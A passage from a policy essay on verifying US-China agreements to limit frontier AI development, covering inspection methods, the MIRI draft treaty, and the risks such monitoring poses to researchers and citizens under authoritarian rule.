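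Inspectors could check a training run if the developer kept a log of it and saved copies of the model at intervals. They would repeat randomly chosen segments on computers that both governments trust. If 5% of the segments were false and the inspectors repeated 60, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The method catches false statements about declared runs, but it cannot reveal undeclared ones, and a clever developer may be able to fabricate a log that passes. Ansari rates the method as still needing research.

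Ansari says the same of meters built into the chips to count their calculations. He cites one estimate that leading companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would come into use 4 years after that. A treaty that depended on such meters might have to wait until the 2030s. He thinks the right standard is that tampering should leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals, because no chip can withstand every attack by a determined state.

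On-site inspection can be used now. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that idle machines stay off. If they still can't tell what a site is doing, they can demand that the owner cut its power, which stops any computing there but is very expensive for the owner. Inspections also take a lot of labour, and inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets. Like every method that starts from a known location, inspections miss hidden sites unless someone reports them.

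Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and espionage as three more layers of checking. These need no new technology, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects them to be critical if governments want verification soon. They can also expose any kind of breach, and a large AI project involves many people who could reveal one. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed more than 1,200 for its Gemini models. A secret project would also need builders and technicians.

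The Soviet germ programme is a warning against relying on insiders to expose violations. If about 40,000 people worked in it on average for 15 years, the West got one decisive defector for some 600,000 years of work. At that rate, an AI project with 500 staff would have less than one chance in a thousand of producing a defector in a given year. This estimate is too low, because most Soviet staff couldn't travel, many didn't know what they were helping to make, and nobody had set up a safe way for them to report it. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, along with anonymous reports and rewards. Beijing would have to allow those meetings and then leave the employees alone, which is hard to believe given its record with lawyers and journalists. As AI systems take over more research, a secret project will also need fewer people, which leaves fewer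 potential defectors.

No single method is good enough, but several weak ones together can be. If three independent checks each have a 30% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one will expose it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That would deter the ordinary cheat in the earlier example, but not the one who expects a decisive lead. The real chance would be lower because the checks are not fully independent, since a government that hides a data centre from satellites will also screen its staff.

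### What the Institute for Progress would build first

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, wants the United States to develop methods of verifying AI agreements before it needs them. Its paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) warns that none of the technologies is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. A reliable agreement today would probably require mass inspections or shutting down data centres. Without better tools, the paper argues, "pacing" AI could become "a euphemism for pausing it".

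IFP recommends a consortium of government, AI companies and philanthropists, led partly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would give researchers access to real hardware, which is hard to get when one rack of advanced chips can cost over $3 million. It would also pay for a pilot data centre in which every part of the system could be checked. The Pentagon's research agency would build prototypes, as it did in the 1960s when it developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

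Its most useful proposal may be a contest in cheating. Each team would get a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements with the other teams about its use. The organisers would offer prizes to teams that broke the agreements undetected and to teams that proved a rival had broken one. Most published results come from owners who cooperated or from attacks the researchers devised themselves. A contest would give a better estimate of p, the chance of discovery, against people who are trying to win.

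IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to learn where foreign governments keep large numbers of chips and how they use them, without relying on anyone's consent. It expects that a deal forced by a crisis before the other tools were ready would depend heavily on these agencies. The Commerce Department would keep a register of AI chips, and American officials would use the new dialogue with Beijing to discuss which checks each side could accept.

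That last step should come early, because Beijing is unlikely to accept a device that only Americans have tested. IFP's wish to tighten chip controls runs into the difficulty Ding raised. Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to work on the problem together. On 24 November Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and could not check.

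### Promises that can be checked now

| Promise | What the other side can check today | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious incidents | Whether the line works and somebody answers | Whether each side reports what it should |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Whether suppliers fill disguised test orders | Whether they screen domestic customers as strictly |
| Test models before release | How published models behave | How models kept in-house behave |
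| Declare all very large data centres | Most sites above 10 megawatts, by satellite | Smaller sites and well-hidden ones |
| Cap the compute in a training run | Known sites, if inspectors may enter | Runs at unknown sites, and much of what known sites compute |
| Slow down AI that improves AI | Very little | Almost everything |
| Keep humans in military decisions | Published doctrine | What commanders and their software do |

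Trust matters less when a promise is easy to keep and breaking it gains little. A government that stays silent about a runaway agent may suffer from it too. A more basic problem is that the incident channel was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials. A monthly test call would show whether the channel was working.

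A promise to screen DNA orders is the easiest to check. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Each government could place such orders with the other's companies and publish how many were filled. Published models are almost as easy to check, particularly the many that Chinese developers release for download, which American testers can examine without permission.

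A cap on training compute is possible today only in a crude form, with a high ceiling, a full declaration of large sites and inspectors who can have the power cut. Both governments would have to be very frightened to accept that. A limit on AI systems that improve other AI systems is even harder to check. This work can pass for ordinary research inside a declared data centre, so inspectors would have to know what the engineers were trying to do as well as how many chips they used. Amodei regards this work as the most urgent thing to slow down, yet a promise to limit it is among the easiest for a government to break without outsiders noticing.

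The Shenzhen understanding on military AI also depends on trust, because an army that let software choose its targets could add a human signature to the record afterwards, and only its own officers would know.

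## What an agreement would do to people living under these governments

Most ways of checking a promise about AI involve watching people as well as machines. Chip registers and interviews with engineers help detect cheating, but a government that jails its critics could use the same records against them. An agreement might also protect people under such a government by keeping it from getting stronger tools of control. Both effects belong in h, the harm term of the break-even condition, so h could be negative if the protection outweighs the harm. In the first example, raising h from 1 to 5 would lower the highest acceptable chance of undetected cheating from one third to about 7%, while an h of −1 would raise it to 47%.

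### The MIRI draft

The most demanding proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen draft articles of a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council. Other countries could join, and the Council might admit some of them, but its members could amend the treaty without anyone else's vote.

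The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Within 120 days, every member would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a registered building, where inspectors, cameras or devices on the chips would monitor their use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would notice the rule. Someone cheating with that many chips would need about two years to reach the banned level. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory onward.

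The research rules are more unusual. Members would have to stop work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and could not fund, publish or teach it. Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who break the ban. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they work.

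Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think the alternative would require more surveillance. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, less than one H100 chip could do what 16 do now, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore calls for monitoring some thousands of specialists, to avoid having to monitor everyone.

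States outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any state, member or not, worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate for a measured attack. The draft forbids using such attacks for conquest or regime change. The Council would review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

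This matters most for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan would accept inspections without joining, as it does under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Its 23 million people live outside the Communist Party's rule, and Beijing could describe a strike on their chip factories as protection against superintelligence. A global treaty would need to rule that out more firmly than this text does.

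### Whether the race is worse

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". A government could abuse its control over centralised computing, its monitoring of training runs or its tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and perhaps nobody could ever remove them. Postponing superintelligence would give societies time to build institutions that could share that power.

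This is a strong argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. A prisoner in Xinjiang would have little hope of freedom if the Party controlled such a system, and no guarantee of it if a few American executives did. But accepting the argument means weighing a possible future tyranny against abuses that could begin as soon as the treaty takes effect. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away would give more weight to the abuses.

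The argument also does not justify every article of a treaty. A treaty could postpone superintelligence without handing researchers' names to the police, so its defenders must justify each kind of monitoring separately. They suggest shared control, narrow powers and openness about how governments use those powers as safeguards. Their examples of existing powers come mostly from the United States, which already inspects nuclear plants and restricts exports. An American who thinks an inspector has abused those powers can sue or go to a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer would have to complain to courts that the Party controls.

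### Standing, and a reason to watch researchers

The draft would make Beijing one of two governments running the world's most important security agreement. It would also give Washington a reason to want the Party to stay in power, because a revolution could leave registered chips unguarded and inspectors with no government to deal with. Something similar happened at the end of the Cold War. On 31 July 1991 George H. W. Bush signed a treaty in Moscow to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The next day, in Kyiv, he warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", partly because his government feared the violent break-up of a nuclear power. Ukrainians voted for independence four months later. A president with an AI treaty to protect might be just as reluctant to support a democracy movement in China.

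The danger to researchers is more direct. The papers describing three leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, list 544 contributors. An agency that monitored people like these would know whom they met and when they changed jobs. The draft requires each government to punish forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Where courts convict lawyers of subversion for defending their clients, prosecutors could use a charge of forbidden research in the same way. They could also use it to keep people in the country. The Soviet authorities refused exit visas to many Jews on the grounds that they had once had access to secrets.

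A defender can answer that the treaty might add little surveillance because Beijing already watches these people. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. But the treaty would make that surveillance an international duty, and if American officials objected to an arrest, Beijing would reply that it was doing what they had asked.

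### Freezing the balance between regimes

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped democracies would use such a lead to isolate their worst rivals and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for supporting democracy. A long halt would make that impossible. The MIRI draft also suggests offering security and access to AI infrastructure to attract members. These offers would benefit dictators in small countries as well as democracies. If this kept cruel governments in place for decades, the harm would last longer than the one generation Margalit allows.

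How much people under these governments would lose from an agreement depends on whether a democratic lead in AI would have helped them. South Korea has been far ahead of North Korea in almost every technology for decades, but this has not made North Koreans freer. Such leads may help persuade an autocrat's subjects that another system works better, but they rarely give outsiders a way to change the government. A freeze would also stop autocrats from gaining a decisive advantage. For most people outside China, that protection is probably worth more than the lost chance of spreading democracy through AI, though people inside China could reasonably disagree.

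### The surveillance a treaty would leave alone

Police in China can use face recognition without superintelligence or a very large training run. The draft agreement lets governments keep using existing models and encourages new AI for particular applications. Training a face-recognition system takes far fewer calculations than the agreement's lower limit for training, so a company supplying the police would not have to ask for approval.

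In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured what this technology does for China's rulers. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 and matched them with government purchases, including 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies. They compared the data by prefecture, an administrative area below the province, and by quarter.

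When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The same agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because restless places buy more AI and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which affected whether unrest also broke out in a given prefecture on days when people were protesting somewhere in China. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI. Each additional standard deviation of police AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and the same increase in a combined measure of AI and cameras cut it by half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

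The result is good but not conclusive evidence that facial recognition helps suppress unrest. Police chose how much AI to buy, unlike the weather, so places that bought more may have differed in ways the economists could not measure. In two of the four versions of the main estimate, the one-quarter reduction is statistically significant only by a loose standard. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data also predate today's language models, which ASPI has since found being used for censorship in several languages.

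Repression also helped the companies. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, some of it for ordinary businesses, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had unrest of their own.

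The MIRI draft could make all this worse by moving engineers toward work for the police, though a treaty does no such harm merely by leaving the subject out. If Chinese companies had to stop research on general-purpose AI, many of their staff would turn to the applications that remained legal, and the police are a dependable customer for these. Democracies could limit the damage without Beijing's consent by refusing to buy from companies that supply the police in Xinjiang and by adopting the export limits that ASPI proposes.

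### Soldiers who can refuse

The best argument that an AI agreement would weaken repression starts from the fact that rulers need people to carry out their orders. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Besides its many informers, East Germany's secret police then had about 91,000 employees in a country of some 16 million people. At that ratio, China would need nearly eight million secret police. Each would draw a salary, have relatives among the public and be able to refuse an order.

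AI that could read every message, choose whom to arrest and direct armed drones would make a ruler much less dependent on the people who enforce his orders. He would have fewer officers to pay or fear, and he could use force against a crowd without relying on soldiers who might hesitate. A limit on more capable systems would delay this change.

Beraja and colleagues found that a year after police departments bought facial-recognition AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. AI seems to have replaced some patrols but not the people who interpret its results. More capable models could replace those people too.

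Rulers' dependence on human enforcers has never reliably protected people. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army put him on trial, and other units carried out the massacre. A ruler needs only enough obedient people, and even a modest improvement in AI lowers that number. But when an order requires fewer people, each refusal matters more. The last few steps towards full automation may therefore be the most dangerous, and a cap could delay them.

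The longer governments wait to sign an agreement, the less it would delay the use of AI for repression. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously need limits on their use, only on the training of better ones. Developers have since released much stronger models, and a treaty signed now would leave those in place. If some of them can already do most of an analyst's work for the secret police, a cap on training would come too late to prevent that use.

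### A calmer rivalry and more visitors

An agreement might also make it harder for officials to justify closed laboratories and travel bans by pointing to American competition. Governments that believe they are in a race can call any leak a betrayal and accuse any critic of helping the enemy.

The Cold War offers only weak evidence that better relations with an authoritarian government would do much to ease repression. Soviet police arrested activists monitoring compliance with the Helsinki Accords in the 1970s despite better relations with Washington, and repression eased only under Gorbachev, who had his own reasons to reform. An AI treaty would also create new secrets for officials to guard, such as which training methods it bans.

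Contact between experts on both sides is a more concrete benefit. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who led the Soviet side, also advised Gorbachev on arms control. The project allowed American scientists to show that monitoring was practical and Soviet reformers to show that foreign visitors did not ruin the country's security. Under the MIRI draft, American inspectors would work permanently at Chinese data centres, where they might form similar contacts.

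Such contacts mostly reach an elite, and some of its members suffer for them. Before the Iraq war, UN weapons inspectors had the right to interview scientists in private. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that all eleven people the inspectors had asked in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at the government's monitoring office. The MIRI draft allows the home state to oversee interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct. A Chinese engineer interviewed with an official present is unlikely to say anything her government does not want to hear.

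### Who speaks for the people affected

In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite a statement in which tens of thousands of people asked for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe. In a democracy, elections, surveys and newspapers give some idea of whether the public agrees. The Human Rights Foundation warned that silence in China is not consent. A treaty that required public support in both China and a democracy would therefore depend on the Chinese Communist Party's account of what Chinese citizens want.

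The draft gives these citizens no seat, and the International Labour Organization's experience suggests that adding one would not be enough. Since 1919, each member country has sent delegates for workers and employers as well as for its government, and they vote independently. But China's workers' delegate comes from the official trade union, which the Communist Party controls. A citizens' delegate under an AI treaty would probably come from a similar body.

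Exiles can speak more freely, but nobody inside the country can elect or dismiss them. Their interests also differ. A Uyghur organisation may care most about surveillance cameras in Xinjiang, an exiled lawyer about arrests, and a former AI engineer about travel restrictions. None of them can say whether a prisoner in Ürümqi would accept more surveillance to reduce the risk of an extinction that would kill her too. In 1973, by contrast, Soviet Jewish activists could sign an appeal for the Jackson amendment in their own names.

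A reasonable minimum is to let such people examine a treaty before a democracy ratifies it. Legislators should publish the monitoring articles and ask exiled lawyers, rights groups and engineers how the police could misuse them. These witnesses know better than most American negotiators how a Chinese prosecutor would read an article. But they should not have a veto, because nobody has authorised them to refuse protection from a catastrophe on behalf of 1.4 billion people. Once the treaty is in force, its technical staff should also accept complaints from individuals without first asking those individuals' governments.

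### A clause on names

A witness of this kind might ask for a limit on what governments can do with the information they collect. The clause could read:

> A party may use information about an identifiable person that it gained through this agreement only to check compliance with the agreement.

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou tells inspectors about her work, and her file also records that she has met a foreign journalist. The clause would forbid the police to use the file in a subversion case against her. But the clause would conflict with other parts of the MIRI draft. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, bans retaliation against them and their families, and directs members to offer them asylum. It also requires the technical staff to give Washington and Beijing everything they receive, unfiltered. Read literally, this requirement would give a Chinese whistleblower's name to her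 own government, so the clause needs an explicit exception for names.

Chinese courts would not enforce the clause. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already requires a clear purpose for using personal data and applies to state bodies, yet it has not stopped the police from watching dissidents. The Executive Council would not enforce the clause either, because China could veto any finding against itself. The clause therefore needs a means of enforcement that does not depend on Chinese courts or China's consent.

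The most reliable protection is to keep the information from the police. Inspectors checking a training run need to know how many chips it used and for how long, not who wrote each line of code. If they need names, the technical staff could keep those names outside China. Beijing's own agency would still have the information it already holds, but the treaty would not give it more.

A foreign overseer could watch how each side uses the rest. Under a 2010 agreement with the European Union, the US Treasury can search European bank-transfer records only in terrorism cases, and an EU-appointed overseer in Washington can block searches. Even between democracies this had trouble, and in 2011 the body that supervised Europol, the EU's police agency, found the American requests too vague to check properly. Beijing would resist giving an outsider this kind of access to its police, though it might accept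 an overseer inside the treaty's own offices.

An agreement also needs a way to detect when an engineer disappears. Inspectors could ask to see every monitored researcher once a year, which would mean about two short meetings each working day for the 544 contributors to the three Chinese models. An official in the room could stop researchers from speaking freely, but inspectors would still notice if someone was missing. The draft already gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain, and the same deadlines could apply to a missing researcher. Beijing could say that she was under arrest for fraud, so the agreement should also entitle inspectors to visit her and see the charges.

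The United States would then need a penalty it could impose alone without making everyone less safe, which rules out suspending the cap. The draft requires an American inspector's signature for every medium-sized training run in China, so Washington could withhold approval from a company until inspectors had seen its missing employee. The company would lose useful products while the safety limits stayed in force, and its managers would have a reason to argue for her with officials. Beijing could retaliate by withholding its signature from American companies, so Washington should use the penalty only for serious cases and agree on the conditions beforehand.

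A security ministry could still arrest an engineer and accept the consequences, and the clause would not protect people inspectors don't expect to meet.
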